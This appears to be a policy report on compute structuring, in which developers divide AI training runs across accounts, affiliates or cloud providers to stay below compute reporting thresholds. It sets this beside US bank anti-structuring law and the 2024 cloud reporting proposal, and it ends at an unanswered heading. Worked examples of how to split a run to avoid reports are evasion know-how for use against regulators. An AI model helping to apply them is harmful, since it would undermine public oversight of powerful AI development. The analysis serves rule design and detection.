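# Splitting AI training runs across accounts and cloud providers to stay below compute reporting thresholds

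## What a compute threshold counts and how a run could be divided

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that require a company to file a report, register or obtain a licence if it trains an artificial intelligence model with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. This amount is called a reporting threshold. The two best-known thresholds are 10^26 operations, from a US executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, and 10^25 operations, from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Developers often rent compute, and they can rent it from several places at once. A developer might therefore divide one large training run among many accounts, sister companies or cloud providers, so that each handles too little to require a report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the banking offence of breaking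 up a cash transaction to avoid reporting it.

### How to count a training run

A large AI model consists of a huge set of numbers called parameters. During a training run, computers feed the model text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error. They repeat these steps for weeks or months. Most of the computation goes into pre-training, which gives the model its general knowledge, and shorter rounds of fine-tuning then adapt it. Training runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, and engineers connect thousands of them into a cluster to train one model.

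Compute thresholds count FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is typically a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older chip that manages 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take one A100 about half a million weeks.

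*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to calculate the total compute of a real training run. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The second multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. The two methods generally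 agree to within a factor of two.

Who does the counting matters a great deal when a run is divided. The parameter method gives the same total however many suppliers took part, but it needs the model's design and the size of its training data, which developers guard closely. The chip method needs little more than the number of chips and the hours they ran, which a cloud company has on its invoices, but only for its own chips.

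*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute, so even an honest developer has to choose what to include. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues consider whether a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and then combines them into one should count the total as 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest component, partly for practicality and partly because combining models tends to pool the abilities they already have. Under this convention, a developer could divide a run without using a second account. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could hide FLOP this way, but they know of no evidence that the practice is common.

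### Why regulators use compute as a trigger

A regulator who wants to learn about powerful models before they are finished has few things to measure. Test scores exist only once there is a model to test. Compute can be estimated much sooner, because a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars first works out how many chips it needs and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should begin when the developer commits its resources to pre-training, between a few days and two weeks before it starts.

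Outsiders can also check how much compute was used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the data that compute providers (companies that rent out computing power) already hold. Providers record the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use for billing, and customers can hardly falsify those records. Providers don't need to see the customer's code or data to collect this information.

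A compute threshold would be of little use if compute were unrelated to risk. Researchers have observed that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a pattern they call scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm, though both relationships are loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want thresholds to serve only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

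They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute ends up with a weaker model. This reasoning holds for cutting compute but not for dividing a run. A divided run uses the same total compute and produces much the same model, but each outsider can count only part of the compute.

### Three quantities a rule can count

Regulators can base a duty on the total operations in a run, the speed of a cluster, or the capacity a customer rents. People often confuse these measures, and splitting a job affects each one differently.

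The 10^26 and 10^25 figures above are total operations over the whole run, so a slow cluster also reaches the threshold, but later than a fast one.

Cluster speed is a property of the hardware, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. The 2023 US order required reports on clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, interprets one clause of the order as counting 10^26 operations only if they ran on a cluster of that speed. On that reading, a developer could have avoided the clause without dividing the run, by training for longer on a smaller cluster.

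Rented capacity is the amount of computing hardware available to one customer, measured in chips or combined speed. It is a natural measure for know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require providers to identify their customers. Erben and colleagues describe a scheme in which cloud companies would identify any customer with access to more than a set amount. The duty would depend on the capacity available to the customer, so nobody would have to work out how the customer used it.

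### Sequential and parallel splits

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe two ways of dividing a run. (They add a further tactic, disguising a training job as some other kind of work, which divides nothing.)

In a sequential split, the developer trains the model up to some point with one account or provider, saves the partly trained parameters, and continues from there with the next. Seferis and Fist rate this the most straightforward and economical option for an evader because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the engineering.

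In a parallel split, several accounts or providers train full copies of the model at the same time, each on a different share of the data, and periodically exchange their changes to keep the copies in sync. Large clusters already train this way inside a single building, but their chips typically exchange updates after every step, over very fast connections. Links between separate providers are much slower, so a parallel split relies on low-communication training, a family of methods in which the groups synchronise only occasionally. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the groups in INTELLECT-1, a run conducted over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes. Whether a parallel split is worthwhile depends on how much speed and quality the run loses.

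A developer can make either split across accounts, affiliates or providers, and these differ in who holds the information needed to link the pieces. If the accounts are all at one provider, that provider already has every record and only needs to recognise that the accounts belong together. If the split is across affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership or control, a provider needs to know who owns whom, which it learns only if it asks and gets a true answer. If the split is across providers, each may know its customer well without knowing that the customer is also using other providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* rates detection in this last case as challenging unless providers share information.

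### A worked example

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

Splitting the run between two providers is enough to keep each below 10^26. A developer could use 32,000 chips at one provider for 45 days and then 32,000 at another for 45 days, or use 16,000 at each for the full 90 days. Either way, each provider counts 5 × 10^25.

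Seferis and Fist suggest that providers start paying attention at 10^24 FLOP, one hundredth of the reporting threshold, because a developer may have split a run into pieces. The developer would need more than 100 pieces to keep each one under 10^24 FLOP. If the pieces ran in parallel over 90 days, each would use about 320 chips.

| How the developer divides 10^26 FLOP | Chips per piece | Time per piece | FLOP per piece | Peak speed per piece |
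|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 32,000 | 90 days | 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Two stages in sequence | 32,000 | 45 days | 5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Two halves in parallel | 16,000 | 90 days | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Just over 100 stages in sequence | 32,000 | about 21 hours | just under 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Just over 100 pieces in parallel | about 320 | 90 days | just under 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

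The chips column shows that a sequential split does not reduce the capacity the developer rents at each provider, although it lowers the operations performed there. A rule on rented capacity would therefore still cover every stage. A parallel split lowers both operations and capacity. The speed column shows that even the undivided run uses a cluster with less than a third of the speed specified in the 2023 US order.

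The two-way split also has less margin than it seems. A provider that can't measure utilisation and assumes its chips ran at full speed would put the whole run at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each half would then count as 1.25 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, and the developer would need a third provider. The run takes 139 million chip-hours if actual utilisation is 20%, and 46 million if it is 60%.

A hundred-way split would be hard to arrange in practice. If the pieces ran in sequence, the developer would have to find a free block of 32,000 chips more than a hundred times, for just under a day each time. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so most of those stages would have to return to the same few companies under different accounts or names. If the pieces ran in parallel, each would need only 320 chips, and blocks of that size are much easier to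 find. But a hundred separate companies renting out H100s would still be hard to find, and some pieces would probably end up at the same provider, which would hold the records for all of them.

At $2.95 per H100-hour, the rate for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the 69 million chip-hours cost about $205 million, and a piece of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million. Prices vary by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would put the run between $190 million and $245 million. Heim and Koessler estimated only $70 million in 2024, but they assumed $1.80 an hour, and their total implies chips running at about 70% of peak. These figures cover chip rental for the final run and leave out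 staff, experiments and any extra cost of dividing the run.

### Structuring and the ordinary use of several clouds

Many companies buy computing power from more than one provider for reasons unrelated to thresholds. On a bill this size, the gap between the two October price measures is about $55 million, and although the measures aren't strictly comparable, a gap that large is reason enough to compare providers' prices. A single provider might not have 32,000 chips free when a developer wants them. Having a second supplier also helps if there is an outage or a contract dispute. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has partnerships with both Amazon's and Google's clouds.

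Using several cloud providers often doesn't involve dividing a training run. A company may train a model on one cloud and serve its users from another, or train two unrelated models in two places. Even spreading one run over two providers is not in itself compute structuring, which Seferis and Fist define by its aim of avoiding regulation. The test is therefore whether the developer would have divided the run the same way without a threshold. A developer that splits a run to get a lower price and reports the full total has not evaded regulation.

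A run split to avoid reporting can look the same to a provider as one split for ordinary business reasons. Suppose a developer does 60% of a 10^26-operation training run on one cloud and 40% on another because neither had enough chips. Each provider counts less than 10^26 operations, so if only providers have to report, the run goes unreported even though nobody meant to hide it. A rule that adds the pieces together would cover this developer, but a ban on splitting runs to avoid reporting would not. Purpose is also hard to prove from invoices, unless the pieces are suspiciously close below the threshold or the developer pays extra for an arrangement that makes no commercial sense.

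### Whether anyone has done it

As of early December 2026, searches of research papers, the web and recent news found no documented case of a developer deliberately dividing a training run to stay below a compute threshold, only hypothetical accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes what a malicious actor can do across several cloud providers but gives no example of it happening. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* concludes that low-communication methods make splitting a run in parallel much more feasible than before, but leaves open how likely anyone is to try it. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats training spread over small, unmonitored clusters as a danger that depends on further technical progress.

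The closest real cases involve access to restricted chips. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where they can lease Nvidia hardware that US export controls keep out of China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* relays a Wall Street Journal account of four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, carrying about 4.8 petabytes of training data to use on rented servers there. These companies moved whole jobs to another country to reach better chips, and neither report describes splitting a job to stay under a reporting threshold. The reports show that some developers will go to considerable trouble when a rule restricts their access to compute.

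The lack of known cases of run-splitting is weak evidence that nobody would try it. A successful attempt would leave no public trace, and until recently there was little to evade. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP around the time President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, so hardly anyone had a run big enough to be worth dividing while the order was in force.

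## The US bank rule on cash reports

US banks must report large cash transactions to the government, so customers who want to avoid a report keep each transaction small. The Treasury responded with an aggregation rule, which adds small transactions together, and Congress made it a crime to divide transactions on purpose to avoid a report. This crime is called structuring, and people sometimes commit it without knowing it is illegal. A regulator who wants to stop compute structuring, in which developers hide a large training run by splitting it into pieces, would need a version of one or both measures and could learn from decades of results in banking.

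### What a bank reports and what it adds together

*Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment that involves more than $10,000 in cash. The bank, not the customer, files the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

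Without an aggregation rule, a customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. The Treasury added one in 1987 to deal with this, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in, or more than $10,000 out, during one business day. A bank's domestic branches count as one bank. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day, so a shopkeeper can't avoid a report by splitting a deposit between Saturday and Sunday.

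The rule covers one person at one bank on one day. A bank does not have to find out what its customer did at other banks, and it does not add $9,900 on Monday to $9,900 on Tuesday. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), an answer on a site for bank compliance staff, considers a wife who deposits $4,000 in a joint account on the same day that her husband deposits $7,000 in a business account. The bank received $11,000 from one household but does not have to file a report, because neither spouse made both deposits and the deposits were for different owners.

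It is harder to decide whether to combine the cash transactions of companies with a common owner. Under FinCEN's 2012 guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, a bank presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, but it adds their transactions together if it finds that they aren't, for instance because they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills.

Banks also interpret the word "knows" in the rule differently. Bank staff told GAO that keeping track of the person who hands over the cash, who may not be a customer, was one of their main difficulties with the rule. One large bank starts recording that person's details at $500, while three other large banks start at $10,000. A courier who makes four $4,000 deposits for different companies would probably trigger a report at the first bank but might not at the other three.

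### Dividing transactions as a crime

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal for anyone seeking to evade a report to cause a bank not to file it, cause a bank to file a false or incomplete one, or "structure or assist in structuring" a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

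The offence is much broader than the aggregation rule because it isn't limited to one bank or one day. A customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days can be guilty even though the bank never had to file a report. That example comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

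In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what the government had to prove about the customer's state of mind. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, which gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without reporting it. The official lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cashier's checks, each from a different bank and each for less than $10,000.

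No aggregation rule could have caught this, because each bank saw one customer buy one modest check. Every bank complied with the law. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring, along with his wife and the casino employee who had gone with them. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Ratzlaf if he had known about the banks' reporting duty and tried to get around it. The jury convicted him, and he appealed, arguing that he hadn't known structuring was illegal.

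The Supreme Court agreed with him by five votes to four. The ban already required a purpose of evading the report, and the penalty clause at the time applied to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that the word "willfully" would add nothing if the government had to prove only that purpose. The government replied that ordinary people do not structure deposits innocently. Ginsburg thought they might, and described a small business owner who deposits $9,500 in cash twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce her chance of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

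Eight months after the decision, Congress gave the anti-structuring section its own penalty clause, which left out the word "willfully". The government must now prove that a person divided the transactions, knew that banks have to report cash above $10,000, and meant to prevent the report. TIGTA explains that the government doesn't have to prove that the person knew dividing the transactions was illegal, or that the money came from a crime. Ginsburg's business owner would be guilty under the current law. The government's lawyer had conceded that she would also be guilty under his reading of the old law.

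A developer's equivalent of her motive would be something like commercial secrecy. If Congress had banned splitting training runs in the same words, a company that held each piece of a run below a reporting threshold only to keep its plans out of government files would have committed the offence.

### Who was caught

TIGTA reviewed how the IRS's criminal investigators used this law between the 2012 and 2014 fiscal years. Its auditors randomly sampled 306 of 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets through a civil process, mainly for structuring. They dropped five that didn't fit and couldn't classify another 23. Of the remaining 278, they found illegal money or other illegal activity in 26 and no sign of either in the other 252, or 91%. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252, and in the other 231 the government kept $17.1 million.

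Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators worked mainly from the pattern of deposits, obtained a warrant, seized the account, and usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 cases the owners gave a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners fought the forfeiture through to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

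The 91% figure covers only one kind of case, so it doesn't show that nine in ten people who structure deposits are honest. When investigators can tie cash to drug sales, they can use the money-laundering laws, and the case might never be recorded as mainly about structuring. The figure does show how hard it is to tell from a pattern of deposits why someone made them.

The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money over structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, maintained that his agents had never broken the law. He pointed out, in a reply that appears in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing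 anti-structuring cases*, that the statute does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. Some members of Congress considered this a flaw in the law, and Money Laundering News (2017) reported that a bipartisan group had reintroduced a bill to restrict such seizures. Congress enacted the restriction in 2019 as part of the Taxpayer First Act. Structuring is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize structured money only if it comes from an illegal source or if the owner was concealing some other crime.

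### Suspicion below the line

Banks also file suspicious activity reports, typically on transactions of $5,000 or more that they think may involve a crime. Structuring is one of the crimes they look for. The government can learn from these reports about a customer who makes a string of $9,900 deposits, even though no single day's total requires a cash report.

Banks have had trouble deciding how suspicious to be of transactions just under the $10,000 reporting threshold. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Its first answer, reprinted in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, is that a bank need not file a suspicious activity report merely because transactions are at or near $10,000. The duty to report arises only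 when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025).

A compute provider in the same position would need more evidence than a customer's total stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A second account paid from the same source might be enough, or a job that ends suddenly and is followed by a similar order from a new company.

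### What happens to the reports

Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to a 2026 letter to FinCEN from the chairmen of the House Financial Services Committee and one of its subcommittees. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search system to open about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. For 2023 alone, the figure was under 3% when GAO also counted the agencies' internal systems.

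These numbers can overstate or understate use. An officer can download 5,000 reports in one batch and read none of them, and another can get what she needs from the summary screen without the system logging anything. The unopened reports are still useful, because investigators mostly search the collection for a suspect's name. About 96% of the agencies in GAO's survey had used cash reports since 2021, and in fiscal 2025 nearly 67% of the IRS's criminal investigations had a main subject who appeared in at least one report. But 90% of agencies in the survey could have worked from suspicious activity reports instead, most of them just as efficiently.

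Officers also told GAO that the cash report is useful because criminals try to avoid it, and staying under $10,000 makes them behave oddly enough for bank staff to notice. Banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year on suspicious activity reports between 2019 and 2023. Officials made this argument about their own programme, and there is no control group to test it against, but it fairly describes what happened to many of the people in TIGTA's sample.

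The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never changed it. GAO calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation, and that this level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill to raise it to $30,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was also considering an increase, which would take into account how long a bank has known the customer.

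### Four things a compute version must settle

Anyone drafting or judging a compute rule can take four questions from the bank rules: whose compute use the rule adds together, over what period, what the provider must know, and whether evasion is an offence.

| What the rule must settle | Bank cash rule | Main choices for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use counts together | Transactions by, or on behalf of, one person | One account, one company, or all companies under one owner |
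| Over what period | One business day | A fixed number of days, or the whole training run |
| What the provider must know | That the transactions belong together | Only what staff happen to notice, what the provider's own records show, or what it would learn by asking who owns the customer |
| Whether evasion is an offence | Yes, if the person knew of the reporting duty and meant to prevent the report | No offence, an offence on the bank model, or one that also requires knowledge of the ban |

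Some US cash reporting rules outside banking suit compute better than the bank rule, for example in the period over which they add up amounts. A person who carries cash over the US border must report it if the total passes $10,000 in one calendar day, but under the eCFR's definitions the period becomes "one or more days" if the purpose is to evade the report. This keeps the test simple for honest travellers without letting evaders benefit from waiting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) covers car dealers, jewellers and other businesses that take cash. If a customer pays for one purchase in instalments, the seller adds up what it receives within a year of the first payment. Of the cash reporting rules, this is the closest to one that would count a training run's compute from start to finish.

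The casino regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, sets a stricter standard for knowledge. A casino is deemed to know about related transactions if any employee learns of them on the job, including by examining its books, records and logs. Under that standard, a cloud company would be deemed to know that two customers were the same project if an account manager knew it, even if the manager never told the compliance team.

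Congress's 1994 choice on intent made convictions easier, but it also brought in people who didn't know they were breaking the law. The Treasury had proposed an inexpensive remedy in 1988, which was for banks to tell their cash customers about the ban, but it withdrew the proposal the following year, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Ratzlaf*. Compute customers sign long contracts, so adding a paragraph of warning would cost almost nothing.

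### One developer, three affiliates, four providers

Suppose a rule requires a report at 10^26 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26. It rents the chips through three affiliates, each of which signs with the same four providers, making twelve contracts of 10^25 FLOP each. If all twelve run in parallel for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run needs about 38,600 H100s, or roughly 3,200 per contract.

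| Who is added together | Total FLOP | Report at 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| One affiliate at one provider | 10^25 | No |
| All three affiliates at one provider | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| One affiliate at all four providers | 4 × 10^25 | No |
| All three affiliates at all four providers | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Someone has to link both the affiliates and the providers to find the run's total compute. A rule modeled on the bank rule would have each provider add up the use it knows belongs to one customer, so even a provider that identified every affiliate would count only its own share, 3 × 10^25 operations.

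The period over which compute is counted can make the rule fail by itself. The whole run performs about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a daily window would miss it even if the developer had put everything in one account under its own name. A calendar quarter is long enough, but a run that starts in the middle of one quarter and ends in the middle of the next puts only 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each. A rolling 90-day window catches that run, but it misses one that uses two-thirds as many chips for 135 days, because no 90-day stretch then contains more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the whole run, however long it lasts, avoids these problems, but the provider then has to know where one run ends and the next begins.

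If a compute offence used the bank wording, the twelve contracts would be a single act of structuring with "one or more" providers, whether or not any provider had to file a report. The offence would also cover a salesperson who helped to plan the split, much as prosecutors charged the casino employee who went from bank to bank with Ratzlaf. The developer's defence would be that it had a business reason for using three affiliates and four clouds. That might well be true, and a prosecutor would need something like internal messages to show otherwise. The bank offence also covers only "domestic" institutions, so a developer could weaken the case by moving some contracts abroad.

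A lower reporting threshold would reveal the separate parts of a split training run. If providers had to combine affiliates and report at 2 × 10^25, the regulator would receive four reports of 3 × 10^25, and an official who saw the same owner's name on all four could add them up, which no single provider can do. The Treasury has a similar power over cash. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, it can order a group of institutions or businesses in a particular area to report transactions at whatever amount it chooses, if it has reasonable grounds to think this is needed to prevent evasion. The drawback of a lower threshold is more reports about people who have done nothing unusual, which is how FinCEN came to hold 167 million reports.

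A simpler way to get the total is to ask the developer, which knows about all twelve contracts because it arranged them. The law on cash reports allowed something similar. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Ratzlaf* that the Treasury could have required the customer to file as well as the bank, but chose the bank alone. However, a duty on the developer depends on the developer telling the truth, and a company that has gone to the trouble of setting up three affiliates may not.

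### Where cash and compute part ways

A bank teller can count cash exactly, but a cloud provider has to estimate utilisation, so two honest providers could disagree about whether the same job passed the threshold. A rule in chip-hours would be easier to apply, but it would treat efficient and wasteful developers alike.

Large compute rentals can be reported earlier than cash deposits. A bank learns of a deposit when the customer reaches the counter, and the money may be gone the same afternoon, which gives investigators some reason to act before asking questions. A cloud provider learns of a three-month rental when it signs the contract, so a regulator could require the report then and talk to the developer before training begins. In the example above, each of the twelve contracts is worth about $20 million at EconoTimes' late-November rate of $2.95 per chip-hour, and few companies commit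 that much without planning. However, the contract doesn't show what the chips will be used for. A company might rent 3,200 H100s for three months to answer users' questions and never train anything.

The volume of reports would also be far smaller. Few organisations can spend $200 million on a single training run, so officials could read every report above 10^26 FLOP. That might not last, because the price of a FLOP falls as chips improve, which would bring a fixed compute threshold within reach of more developers. Inflation had a similar effect on the $10,000 threshold, lowering its real value over fifty years and pulling in millions of routine deposits, but falling compute prices would act much faster.

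The most awkward difference is probably that developers more often have legitimate reasons to split a training run than depositors have to split cash. Plenty of honest people deposit cash in small amounts, as TIGTA's sample shows, but a person with $50,000 in notes rarely has a good reason to visit six banks in one day. A developer with a large run often has ordinary commercial reasons to use two or three clouds. Splitting is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than it is with cash, and an offence that depends on intent would be harder to prove and easier to misuse. If the law instead required the developer to report the combined total, its reasons for splitting the run would not matter.

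## The 2024 US proposal that cloud providers report large training runs

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to tell the government when a foreign customer rented their machines to train a large AI model. The requirement resembled banks' duty to report large cash transactions, but it had no equivalent of the bank rule that adds small transactions together. It was still only a proposal a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions.

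### From hackers' servers to training runs

The reporting duty began with Executive Order 13984, which was aimed at foreign hackers and did not mention AI. Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, Federal Register, 2021). Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy capacity from a US provider and sell it on. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records of their payment details and internet addresses.

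Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule. The department asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it still had no proposal when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of that order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to propose that providers also report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, published one proposal for both orders on 29 January 2024, 91 days after Biden signed his.

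### Who would report, and about whom

The duty would apply to any US person who rents out basic computing resources such as servers and storage. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that this includes US resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. An Irish subsidiary, for instance, would have no duty of its own, though it might count as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity.

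Providers would report only on foreign customers, so a US developer could train a model of any size for itself without triggering a report. A foreign developer could not avoid the rule just by setting up a US company. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI law database AGORA, reproduces the proposed text, which covers a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". Providers would also have to identify each customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who hold at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The rule would exempt an account only if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons.

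A provider would have 15 days to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction that "results or could result in" the training of a qualifying model. In one of BIS's four examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer, partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, the model is too small to qualify when the parties sign, and the duty to report begins when new information during training changes that.

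The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner and give their contact details, source of payment and internet addresses. For the training run, it would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the security around the model's parameters. It would also list any theft of parameters or source code in the previous four years.

Foreign resellers would send the same report to their US provider, which would have to pass it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A provider would have to suspend a reseller that failed to comply and did not correct the violation. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

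### The single-data-centre condition

Biden left Commerce to decide which models would count, but section 4.2(c)(iii) of his order gave an interim definition. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. The cluster's machines also had to be in a single data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. This wording supports Fenwick's reading that runs on slower clusters did not count.

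The preceding subsection, 4.2(b), uses both numbers as separate triggers. Developers had to report any model above 10^26 operations, and owners had to report any cluster that met the speed and network conditions. A foreign customer's run was reportable only if it met both tests.

Suppose a foreign developer rents 120,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, counting each chip at 10^15 FLOP/s as before. The run performs about 3.7 × 10^26 operations and costs roughly $765 million at the late-November rate of $2.95 per chip-hour. In one data centre, the cluster's peak speed is 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the model meets the definition. If the developer puts 60,000 chips in each of two data centres, neither site reaches 10^20 FLOP/s and the model falls outside the definition, even if the run lasts a year.

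| Run | Peak speed at each site | Total FLOP | Within the interim definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s in one data centre, 90 days | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 3.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 60,000 in each of two data centres, 90 days | 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.7 × 10^26 | No |
| 60,000 in each of two data centres, one year | 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^27 | No |
| 95,000 in one data centre, 90 days | 9.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^26 | No |
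| 110,000 at one provider for 20 days, then 110,000 at another for 20 days | 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably yes |

In the second row, one company could rent both sites to a customer using its real name, under a single contract, and still have nothing to report. The fourth row involves no split, only a cluster slightly below the threshold.

The speed condition largely determined which runs were covered. A cluster of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation, so almost any long run on a qualifying cluster would also have met the operations condition. The order contains no explanation for combining the two conditions. One practical advantage is that a provider knows from its own inventory whether it has such a cluster, and can ignore the rule on training reports if it doesn't.

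BIS left the interim definition out of its proposal and planned to publish the technical conditions separately, in interpretive rules that it could update as the technology changed. It suggested that the conditions might include a threshold for pre-training compute. BIS could have dropped the single-site condition in those rules, but until Commerce published its own conditions, the order's definition was the only one available.

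### Would the proposal have added up a divided run?

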